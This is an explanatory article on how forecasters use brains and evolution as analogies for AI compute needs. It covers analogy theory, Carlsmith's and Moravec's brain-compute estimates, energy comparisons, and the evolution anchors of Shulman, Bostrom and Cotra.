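# Biological Analogies in Forecasting AI Capability Growth: Brains, Evolution and the Limits of the Comparison

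## What a comparison between biology and AI is meant to show

A biological analogy in AI forecasting is an argument that uses a fact about brains or evolution to support a claim about the future of machines. The claim may be about how much computation a system would need to match a human, when engineers will have that much available, or whether abilities will improve gradually or suddenly. Forecasters turn to biology because nobody has a theory of intelligence that would let them calculate these things, and because for most of the field's history the human brain was the only working example of general intelligence that anyone could measure.

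The comparison is as old as AI research. In 1943 the neuroscientists Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described each brain cell as a logic device that is either on or off, and Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* traces today's artificial networks back to that description. In 1958 Frank Rosenblatt presented the perceptron, the first such network that could learn. It read holes punched in a card and predicted whether the next one would fall on the left or the right. The science historian Matthew Cobb calls the 1943 account of the brain "complete rubbish", because real nervous systems are wired quite differently. Artificial networks therefore descend from a mistaken idea about the brain, and this ancestry is weak evidence that a fact about brains will hold for computers.

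### The parts and the units

A neuron is a nerve cell that receives signals from other cells and, if they excite it enough, sends an electrical pulse down a long fibre to the next ones. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes its signal to another, usually by releasing a chemical. Quanta Magazine puts the number of these connections in the brain at 100 trillion, while the Royal Society of Biology's *AI versus the human brain* multiplies 86 billion neurons by about 7,000 synapses each to get about 600 trillion. The two figures differ by a factor of six, and neither measures how much computing a synapse does.

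An artificial neural network is a computer calculation made up of simple units arranged in layers. Networks had three layers in the 1990s and have had dozens or hundreds since the 2010s. Each unit multiplies every input by a number, called its weight, and adds up the results (Quanta Magazine, 2021). These adjustable numbers are the network's parameters, and people often compare one parameter to one synapse. The Royal Society of Biology, for example, says the brain has about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. That ratio implies that GPT-4 has about 2 trillion parameters, a size OpenAI has never confirmed. With the lower count of synapses, the ratio falls to about 50.

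Training a network takes far more computation than running it once. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the weights to reduce them. When the trained network runs, the weights stay fixed and it turns an input into an output. In a small network with a million weights, each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so a single run takes about 2 million arithmetic steps. Training on a billion examples repeats that run a billion times, which takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ steps, plus the work of adjusting the weights.

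A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step in a computation. FLOP is also used for the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is the rate per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. Estimates of the brain's computing are usually rates, whereas the training compute of an AI model is a total. Converting a brain's rate into a total for thirty years of life means multiplying by the number of seconds in thirty years, which is about a billion, or nine orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

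In AI research, a scaling law is a fitted relationship between a model's error and its size, training data or training compute. If, to take an invented figure, error fell by a tenth with every tenfold increase in training compute, a hundredfold increase would leave 81 percent of the original error. Such a curve does not show where human-level ability lies, and forecasters have used biological figures to mark that point. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some reference year. If engineers train a model with 10²⁴ FLOP, using methods that need only a tenth of the compute that the reference year's methods needed for the same result, the effective compute is 10²⁵ FLOP. A biological figure is not tied to any year's algorithms, so a forecaster who uses one as a training requirement has to decide which year's algorithms it assumes.

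### Source, target and the inferred property

The psychologist Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of things, whether or not the things themselves are alike. An argument from analogy draws an inference from that likeness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the usual form: a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further property, so the target has that property or a similar one. The conclusion never follows with certainty. In a 1966 book, the philosopher Mary Hesse set out such arguments in a table with one column for the source and one for the target, and the familiar argument from brains to AI fits this scheme fairly easily.

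| | Human brain (source) | Artificial network (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | Neurons combine signals from many other neurons | Units add up many weighted inputs |
| Known similarity | Learning changes the strength of connections | Training changes the weights |
| Known difference | Neurons come in many types, and slow-acting chemicals alter how they behave | Units are simple, nearly uniform steps in a calculation |
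| Inferred property | Does human-level work with a certain amount of computation | Could do human-level work with about the same amount |

Hesse called the likenesses and differences between the two sides, read across a row, horizontal relations. Vertical relations run down a column and connect the properties of one side with each other. She required these to be causal, so in the brain the known similarities must have some causal connection with the property that the argument transfers. She also required that the known differences include no essential property of the source. Physicists once modelled heat conduction on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable on her account, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

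The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Hesse's conditions as on the right track but too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew of no causal link between these properties and the fluid's attraction to metal points, but he correctly predicted that points would attract lightning too. Hesse also required similarities to be observable without any theory, which would rule out good arguments in mathematics and physics that start from shared equations.

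In 2010, Paul Bartha proposed two tests for analogies in place of a general measure of likeness. First, in the source, the known similarities must be clearly connected to the inferred property. Bartha calls this connection the prior association, and it can be a causal link, a statistical correlation or a mathematical proof. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the target, so the two sides must not differ in a respect on which the connection depends. Counting similarities is not enough to justify an inference. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would conclude from flocks of white swans that congruent lines come in groups.

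Many comparisons between brains and AI do poorly on Bartha's tests. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that image-recognition networks and monkey brains respond to the same pictures in similar ways, although nothing in the networks' training required them to work as a brain does. This surprising similarity supports inferences about vision, but it has very little bearing on how many FLOP a machine needs to do a scientist's job. Size alone does not settle that question either. The Royal Society of Biology points out that a bee performs complex tasks with a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain.

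Whether a difference between brains and AI matters also depends on the argument being made. According to Quanta Magazine, a modern neural network needs between five and eight layers of units to reach the complexity of a single biological neuron. This doesn't affect an argument that intelligent machines are possible, but it does matter if someone equates one neuron with one artificial unit and uses the total to estimate the computing power required. That estimate may be far too low, or it may be about right if most of the neuron's complexity contributes nothing to thought.

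### Four uses, in rising order of what they assume

Forecasters have used biology to prove that an AI capability is possible, to put a bound on the resources it requires, to estimate those resources, and to predict the shape of growth over time. Each use assumes more than the one before it.

Birds and aircraft illustrate all four. In a 1909 deposition, which appears in Smithsonian Education's *The Flight Forebears*, Wilbur Wright said he came to believe human flight was possible because animals with very different bodies flew every day. An engineer who measures how much power a pigeon uses per kilogram has a bound, because at least one design can fly on that much. If the engineer then assumes that a planned aircraft will need the same amount, that is a point estimate. In October 1903, 69 days before the Wrights flew, the New York Times used birds to predict a timetable. The Experimental Aircraft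 Association's *365,249,931 Days Ahead of Schedule* quotes the newspaper's argument that if a bird needs a thousand to ten thousand years to evolve flight, mathematicians and mechanicians might need one to ten million.

The brain is a physical object that runs on about 20 watts and does intelligent things, which shows that physical objects can be intelligent. To conclude from this that AI is possible, we need to assume only that engineers could reproduce the brain's workings, and neurons and chips need hardly resemble each other. People tend to draw stronger conclusions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a common argument that, because evolution produced human intelligence, purposeful engineering should achieve similar results more efficiently. The existence of brains alone doesn't support the claim about efficiency. Wilbur Wright also went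 slightly beyond possibility when he called human flight "possible and practicable" in an 1899 letter to the Smithsonian, which *In Their Own Words* reproduces.

Philosophers distinguish two senses of "plausible". Calling an idea plausible can mean that it deserves investigation or that it has some degree of probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that it is difficult to translate between the two. An analogy may therefore give an engineer good reason to start work without helping a forecaster estimate a probability.

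To set an upper limit on the computation AI will need, a forecaster needs a number as well as an example. If the brain does its work with a certain amount of computation, that amount is enough for some design, but it may not be enough for the designs engineers have now. Using it as a limit therefore assumes that engineers will find methods about as good as the brain's. The forecaster must also decide what the number covers. Quanta Magazine, in an article on energy use, asks whether the brain's training consists of one lifetime of learning or hundreds of millions of years of evolution, and the neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov told the magazine that researchers still debate the right comparison. The same question applies to computation. In length alone, the two periods differ by a factor of about ten million.

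A point estimate also requires that machines will not need much less computation than the brain. Analogies can yield good numbers. Galileo saw points of light on the moon ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight, recognised them as mountain tops catching the sun, as they do on earth, and made a reasonable estimate of the mountains' height. He could do this because light and shadow behave the same way on the moon as they do here. Some nineteenth-century physicists treated atoms as tuning forks and searched the light of heated elements for harmonic patterns, but quantum theory later gave those spectra an entirely different explanation. Estimating AI's computational needs from the brain's would require a common law that determines how much computation intelligence takes in both cells and chips, and nobody has established one.

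Predictions about the shape of growth assume the most, because they compare two histories. They require that whatever set the pace of brain evolution, or something like it, also sets the pace of AI development. The newspaper's 1903 forecast fails Bartha's second test on this point. By its figures, engineers would work a thousand times more slowly than natural selection, although they can plan ahead and copy one another's designs. The episode is limited evidence against such predictions, because people retell it for how badly it failed, and a better-chosen feature of evolution might carry over to engineering.

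Several kinds of evidence bear on these uses. Estimates of the brain's computing power, such as Joseph Carlsmith's, give bounds on the computation needed to run a system, though readers often take them for point estimates. Estimates of the computation in evolution give a very high upper bound on the computation needed to produce intelligence. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model uses both kinds of quantity to make point estimates of training compute, then converts those into dates. The dispute over birds, brains and planes is largely about whether that step is justified. Comparisons of brain size across species, and the change from ape to human, bear on whether ability grows steadily with size or jumps at some threshold. Controlled experiments on how animals, children and networks learn can test whether a connection that holds in one kind of learner holds in another, as Bartha's second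 test requires. Past forecasts provide a check on the point estimates and the predictions of growth, because the forecasters had to name a figure or a date.

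## Estimates of the brain's computing power

Researchers have to infer a FLOP/s figure for the brain from its anatomy, its abilities or its power supply, because the brain has no clock speed and does no floating-point arithmetic. One of the most detailed attempts is Joseph Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know when advanced AI might arrive. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough to perform any cognitive task a human brain can perform, given the right software. He put the chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed at under 10 percent.

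An amount of computing power that is "enough" to match the brain may be far more than the minimum needed. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020) illustrates this with a builder who wants to cross a river with a brick bridge and can study only one existing bridge, made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of the steel, the builder might learn that 100,000 bricks are enough, but someone else may still design a bridge that needs far fewer. It also makes little sense to ask how many bricks are "equivalent" to the steel bridge without saying what the equivalence is for.

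Carlsmith used four methods to estimate the brain's computing power. The mechanistic method adds up the arithmetic needed to model the brain's cells and their signals. The functional method takes the computing power that computers need to do the job of one part of the brain, and scales it up to the whole brain. The limit method divides the brain's power consumption by the least energy physics allows for an operation. The communication method works from the rate at which signals travel between neurons. Carlsmith gave the mechanistic method the most weight.

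### Synapses, firing rates and FLOP per spike

The mechanistic method starts from one multiplication:

synapses × average firing rate × FLOP per spike = FLOP/s

A spike is one of a neuron's electrical pulses. Multiplying the number of synapses in the brain by the average number of spikes per second gives the total number of spikes that reach synapses each second. The modeller then decides how many floating-point operations (FLOP) to count for each arrival. With 10¹⁴ synapses, one spike per second and 10 FLOP per arrival, the estimate is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

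Carlsmith gives each input a range:

| Input | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 100 |
| Product, in FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

In the example above, a tenfold increase in the number of synapses raises the estimate to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and a tenfold cut in the firing rate lowers it to 10¹⁴. Assuming 1 or 100 FLOP per spike instead of 10 also changes the estimate by a factor of ten. Together, the three inputs produce a range of four orders of magnitude, from 10¹³ FLOP/s when all are set low to 10¹⁷ when all are set high.

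The three inputs are estimated from very different evidence. Researchers need an electron microscope to see synapses, which start to decay soon after death, so even a count of them is uncertain by a factor of ten. Firing rates are even harder to measure, because they vary widely and electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, but most neurons in live animals fire between 0.01 and 10 times a second. By one estimate, more than 90 percent of neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex may be nearly silent.

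The brain's energy supply limits the average firing rate, because spikes use a lot of energy. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron in the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. He estimated the actual rate in the cortex at 0.16. Carlsmith gives these energy calculations the most weight and uses a rate of 0.1 to 1, though several of the experts he interviewed used 1 to 10. If 10 is right, the top of his range for the brain's computing power rises to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s.

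For the last input, the simplest model treats an arriving spike as one addition, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP to model how the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds. Carlsmith's upper figure of 100 FLOP covers that and leaves some room for mechanisms nobody understands yet, so it isn't based on any experiment.

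Carlsmith lists nine earlier estimates based on this multiplication, ranging from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷ operations per second. In 1998, Nick Bostrom assumed that signals cross each synapse 100 times a second and reached 10¹⁷. In 2017, Max Tegmark assumed one spike per second and twice as many synapses, and reached 10¹⁵. The rough agreement among the nine estimates adds little confidence, because they differ mainly in their inputs and would all be wrong if counting spikes at synapses is the wrong approach.

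The formula also assumes that an idle synapse requires no computation. Some brain simulations update every synapse at every time step, whether or not a spike has arrived. With one-millisecond steps, that means 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, not counting how much arithmetic each update takes. Carlsmith sees these constant updates as an engineering inefficiency that better hardware could avoid, but he acknowledges that excluding them is a large part of why the range is low.

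A model of the brain must also compute when each neuron fires and how it learns. For firing, Carlsmith multiplies 10¹¹ neurons by 100 FLOP/s at the low end and a million at the high end, which again gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The high figure is enough to run the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for the currents through a neuron's membrane. He allows up to 100 FLOP per spike for learning and adds nothing for the brain's other signals, such as the larger molecules that drift between cells, because most of these are slower, rarer or less precise than spikes. The estimates for learning are especially uncertain because neuroscientists do not know what learning rule the brain follows.

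### How much detail a model needs

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed for whole brain emulation, a simulation that copies a particular brain's workings closely enough to behave as that brain would. Carlsmith reports that their estimates for several levels of detail range from 10¹⁵ to 10⁴³ FLOP/s.

| What the simulation tracks | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
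| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Chemicals involved in the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These estimates are very rough. Carlsmith points out that the 10¹⁸ for spiking neurons doesn't follow from the method used elsewhere in the same list, which would give about 10¹⁹. This tenfold difference matters far less than the choice of row, since the table spans 28 orders of magnitude. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, the consensus fell somewhere between individual spikes and metabolism. That range covers seven orders of magnitude, and people who attend such workshops are not a neutral sample.

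An emulation may also need much more detail than a machine that only has to do the same tasks. Carlsmith illustrates this with the V100, a graphics chip that AI developers used widely in the late 2010s. It has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and runs at about 10⁹ cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one FLOP per transistor per cycle and conclude that it performs 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Neuroscientists who count synapses could be making the same kind of mistake. Recordings from local networks of thousands of neurons are one piece of evidence that they are, because about ten variables can describe the recorded activity.

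An estimate could also be too low if it relies on a simple model that leaves out something the brain's abilities depend on. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. When Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the living worm across a wide range of situations. The main obstacle was that researchers didn't know enough about what each neuron does, not a lack of computing power. The same ignorance affects every estimate for the human brain, which has 86 billion neurons.

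### The cost of imitating one neuron

David Beniaguev and colleagues found that a single neuron is as complex as an artificial network of several layers. Carlsmith examines the 2020 version of their paper. They fed random inputs to the synapses of a detailed computer simulation of one large type of cortical neuron and trained artificial networks to predict what the simulated cell would do in each millisecond. The network that did this accurately had seven layers of 128 channels each and accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. Most of the difficulty came from the currents through one type of receptor, called NMDA. When the researchers removed those currents, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

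Carlsmith calculated how much computation such a network requires. Its first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps into 128 channels, which takes 5.7 million multiply-and-add operations. The other six layers take another 3.4 million. He rounds the total to 10 million for each millisecond of activity, or about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron, counting each multiply-and-add as two FLOPs. If all 10¹¹ neurons required that much, the brain would need about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of the mechanistic range.

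That total is probably too high, because it is calculated as if every neuron were a large cortical cell. About 69 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the head that helps control movement, and most of those are tiny cells with few synapses. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex lowers the total to about 3 × 10²⁰. Beniaguev and colleagues also consider the size of their network an upper bound and expect that a smaller one could perform as well.

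A more basic problem is that predicting a system may take far more computation than the system usefully performs. Meteorologists need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, as Carlsmith notes, but that doesn't mean a hurricane could do a supercomputer's job. To settle part of this question, Beniaguev and colleagues proposed trying to teach a real neuron of this type a task that their seven-layer network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. If the neuron could learn the task, the case for very high estimates would become much stronger. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Carlsmith consulted, was very sceptical that it could.

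Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, argued that the shape of a neuron limits how much extra computation it can do. A neuron receives most of its inputs on dendrites, branches that join up on their way to the cell body. For 1,000 inputs, a model that ignores the branches needs 1,000 additions and one more complex step, for which Carlsmith allows 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. If the inputs instead arrive on ten branches and each branch performs its own complex step, the total rises only to 1,120. Even with one branch for every input, the total would grow about elevenfold. This is a fairly persuasive argument against very high estimates, but it assumes that the model computes every input at every time step. If the model instead processes an input only when a spike arrives, branch steps that need constant updating could raise the total a hundredfold or more.

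### Scaling up from the eye

The roboticist Hans Moravec avoided most of these questions by looking at what one part of the nervous system does. In 1988 he chose the retina, the tissue at the back of the eye, which processes an image before sending it to the brain along about a million nerve fibres. He assumed that the retina detects edges and movement, which in his experience with robot vision took about 100 calculations for each patch of an image. With one patch per fibre and ten images per second, the retina would perform 10⁶ × 100 × 10, or 10⁹, calculations per second. He took the brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ calculations per second. Moravec, and later Ray Kurzweil, used figures like this to forecast when computers would match people.

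Moravec's figure of 10⁹ for the retina may be too low, because the retina also adjusts to changes in brightness, anticipates where a moving object will be and signals when an expected flash fails to appear. The factor used to scale from the retina to the whole brain depends on what one measures. The brain has about 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and perhaps a million times as many synapses. The ratio of weights also varies, because one source gives the retina's weight as 0.02 grams and another as 0.4 grams. Depending on the scaling factor, Moravec's figure implies between 10¹² and 10¹⁵ for the whole brain.

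Newer models of the retina give much higher estimates. Researchers have trained neural networks to predict the spikes that the retina sends to the brain, and Carlsmith estimates that these networks use 10⁷ to 10⁸ FLOP/s for each nerve fibre, compared with Moravec's 1,000. Scaling this up gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Much of the gap is probably because Moravec estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job, while the newer networks have to reproduce its exact output. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as weak evidence that his mechanistic range is too low.

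Carlsmith also tried the method on the visual cortex, the part of the brain that receives signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, an image-recognition network, uses about 10⁹ FLOP to classify a picture. People can recognise about ten images per second, and at that speed the network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. To scale this up, he had to guess what share of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much larger the network would have to be to match human vision fully. His estimates for the brain range from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, depending on these guesses. This range overlaps with the mechanistic one, but he admits that he made up some of the inputs. He compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, a question that may have no sensible answer.

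### Limits from physics and communication

Landauer's principle in physics sets a minimum for the heat released by erasing one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain uses 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. Sandberg made a similar calculation in 2016 with a lower energy per bit and got 1.6 × 10²².

This bound limits how many such operations the brain itself can perform. It is a less certain limit on the FLOP a computer would need to imitate the brain, because a physical process can use very little energy and still take a great deal of arithmetic to simulate. Carlsmith doesn't consider the method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed the limit. Several physicists and neuroscientists he spoke to were confident about that, and his other methods mostly give lower estimates.

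AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, based its estimate on communication instead. It estimated that the brain passes between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ messages per second along its connections. It also found, in a small number of computers, that the speed of sending messages rose roughly in proportion to the speed of arithmetic. If the same proportion held for brains, they would perform about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, but nobody has shown that it does. Engineers choose how to balance arithmetic and communication in a computer, while brains evolved under different constraints and may have a very different balance.

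### Synapses and parameters

Gwern's *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* describes a puzzle that arises from comparing the brain's synapses with a model's parameters, rather than comparing computing speeds. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has about 0.1 trillion parameters, while the brain has, by a loose estimate, 100 trillion synapses. If each synapse is equivalent to many parameters, as some neuroscience suggests, GPT-3 could be less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain. Yet the gap in knowledge and ability doesn't seem that large. Either the brain uses its connections very wastefully, or it has enormous abilities that GPT-3 lacks and that nobody can easily name.

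The same oddity appears in rates of computation. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and performs roughly two FLOP per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word). Producing ten tokens per second takes about 3.5 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is below Carlsmith's range for the brain.

In artificial networks, error falls slowly as a model grows, so a network with a thousandth of the parameters may have much more than a thousandth of the ability. Part of the puzzle comes from assuming that ability is proportional to size. As his own explanation, Gwern speculates that the brain has far more connections than it needs to store what it knows, and that the surplus helps it generalise well from little experience. He proposes testing this by training very large networks briefly on small, varied datasets.

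Another partial answer is that most of the brain has nothing to do with language. The two best-known language regions, Broca's area and Wernicke's area, take up about three of the roughly fifty areas on a standard map of the cortex. If neurons were spread evenly, those regions would contain 6 percent of the cortex's 16 billion neurons, or about a billion. At 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron, they would have 1 to 10 trillion synapses. That is about 6 to 60 times the number of parameters in GPT-3, and about 2 to 20 times the number in PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model that Google announced in 2022.

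The ratio of synapses to parameters is much higher for sight than the roughly one-to-one ratio suggested by the language comparison. Carlsmith estimates that the visual cortex has 1 to 10 billion neurons, which means at least a trillion synapses, while the image generator Stable Diffusion produced convincing pictures in 2022 with about a billion parameters. Either artificial networks use their parameters more efficiently for images than for language, or the visual cortex does a much harder job, such as following movement and guiding action in three dimensions. The language comparison has a similar weakness, since understanding speech draws on much more of the brain than these two regions, and a language model's answers cover far more than grammar and vocabulary.

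A synapse and a parameter also hold different amounts of information. Researchers have estimated that a synapse stores at least 4.7 bits, though other work suggests that some synapses have as few as two distinguishable strengths, or one bit. Computers commonly store a parameter in 16 or 32 bits, but developers can often reduce that without much loss, so a parameter's storage size doesn't show how much learned information it holds.

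### Energy depends on where one draws the boundary

Energy seems to offer a simpler comparison, since everyone measures it in the same units. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used this comparison to defend the energy that AI models consume. The columnist Sarah O'Connor quoted him in 2026 as saying that it "takes a lot of energy to train a human" too, counting 20 years of life and all the food a person eats in that time.

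A brain that uses 20 watts for 20 years consumes about 3.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). Altman mentions food, which powers the whole body, not just the brain. An adult body uses about 100 watts, or 17.5 MWh over 20 years, but this total is somewhat too high because children use less energy. Farming, transporting and cooking the food also take energy. If they used ten times the energy in the food, the total would approach 200 MWh.

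Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated in 2021 that training GPT-3 took about 1,300 MWh. That is about 370 times the energy used by the brain alone and 75 times that used by the body, but only about seven times the figure that includes food production. The human total could also include the energy used in evolution. Twenty years of food for each of the roughly 100 billion people who have ever lived would add more than a trillion MWh, even without counting earlier species. Training GPT-3 took about a billionth of that total.

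The machine's energy figure also depends on what is counted. The 1,300 MWh covers one training run and excludes failed experiments, chip manufacture and the lifetime energy use of the people who wrote GPT-3's training text. After training, copies of the model can also serve millions of users, whereas a person who has spent 20 years growing up can do only one person's work. Altman's comparison is a fair reminder that human ability takes energy to develop, but it can't show which kind of training is more efficient until both sides include the same things.

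The power needed to run a brain-sized computation depends heavily on the hardware. At 5 billion FLOP per joule, which is typical of some older supercomputers, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 200 kilowatts, or 10,000 times the brain's 20 watts. A chip that performs 4 trillion low-precision operations per joule would need 250 watts. The brain's power use therefore doesn't determine how much power a machine would need to do the same tasks.

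### Enough hardware, but no program

If Carlsmith's central estimate is right, hardware fast enough to match the brain has existed since 2008, when the supercomputer Roadrunner first exceeded 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. No program that could do everything a brain does existed then. This does not contradict his estimate, which covers the speed a finished program would need, but not how hard the program would be to find or how much memory it would use. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a simulation on the scale of the human brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every step.

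In machine learning, developers find the program by training, which can take far more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, a billion times the roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP it uses to classify one picture. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, played about five million games against itself in training. These figures come from particular systems and tasks, so a forecaster can't estimate the computation needed to train a machine with human abilities just by multiplying the brain's rate by a billion. The estimate also requires evidence about how much experience the machine would need and how efficiently it would learn.

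## How much computation evolution used, and what its success proves

The human brain is the product of a long evolutionary search, so forecasters have tried to calculate what that search cost and to use the answer as a ceiling on what engineers will need. Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that evolution's success should give people great confidence in AI, and in 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers set the argument out as premises and a conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, credit both men and examine the premises. With the claim about cost added, the argument has four steps:

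1. Evolution, a process without foresight, produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not extremely hard for a process of that kind.
3. Engineers can plan and test ideas deliberately, so they should be able to produce it at no greater cost.
4. Once engineers can afford that cost, they will probably build human-level AI.

Nobody in this debate disputes step 1. In the loose version of step 3, a problem that evolution could solve can't be very difficult, so engineers will find some way to solve it too. In the strict version, engineers rerun evolution on a computer with genetic algorithms, which make random changes to many candidate solutions, keep the best and repeat. Only the strict version requires an estimate of how much computation evolution used.

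Support for step 3 has to come from engineering. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman points to supersonic flight and nuclear fission, which people achieved although they are hard for evolution. But evolution had far larger populations and much more time than engineers. This reasoning could also prove too much, because someone who trusts engineers to solve even problems that are extremely hard for evolution doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

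### Adding up the neurons

The estimate multiplies four numbers:

animals alive at once × neurons per animal × FLOP/s per neuron × seconds = total FLOP

Shulman and Bostrom start the count with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers have electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of the cell. They assume 10¹⁹ insects with 100,000 neurons each, the number in a fruit fly, which makes 10²⁴ neurons. They then multiply by ten to account for all other animals, for a total of 10²⁵.

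The amount of computation needed to simulate each neuron is much less certain. Very simple models need about 1,000 FLOP/s, and models that treat neurons in groups may need only a hundredth or a thousandth of that. The Hodgkin-Huxley model needs 1.2 million FLOP/s, and models of a cell's separate parts need a thousand to ten thousand times as much as that. The range is therefore about 1 to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron.

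They then estimate that a computer would need to run at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. Over a year of about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, that comes to a total of 3 × 10³⁸ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP. The low end seems to be a mistake, because simulating 10²⁵ neurons at 1 FLOP/s each, a billion times faster than real time, would take 10³⁴ FLOP/s. They compare their range with the fastest supercomputer they knew of, which ran at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Computers were then improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace would add 15 orders of magnitude, which would just reach their published low end but fall a thousandfold short of the recalculated one.

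Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report bases its estimate on nematodes instead, the group of tiny roundworms that includes *C. elegans*. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes her derivation. She assumes that the average ancestor had about as much computing power as a nematode, 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over 10¹⁶ seconds.

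| | Shulman and Bostrom, recalculated | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | 10¹⁹ insects, plus a tenfold allowance | 10²¹ nematodes |
| Computation per second | 10²⁵ to 10³⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁵ FLOP/s |
| Time | 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds | 10¹⁶ seconds |
| Total | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

Nematodes account for most of Cotra's total because they are so numerous and have existed for so long. If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, it matches 100 billion nematodes, and the seven or eight billion people alive today perform nearly as much computation as all nematodes combined. But before farming there were fewer than 10 million people, whose brains would have performed less than 10²² FLOP/s, a thousandth of the nematodes' rate. Humans have also existed for only a small fraction of the time nematodes have.

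Insects are closer to worms in total neuron count. At 302 neurons each, 10²¹ worms have about 3 × 10²³ neurons. Shulman and Bostrom use a deliberately generous figure of 10²⁴ for insects, but most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons each. At 3,000 each, insects would have a tenth as many neurons as the worms. Under either estimate, nearly all the computation takes place in very small brains.

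Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast, puts evolution's total computation at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, but her report gives 10⁴¹. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) also gives 10⁴¹. It lists 10⁴⁵ as a separate estimate by the forecaster Ege Erdil, who started from the energy the earth receives from the sun, so the retrospective's figure may be Erdil's estimate mistaken for Cotra's.

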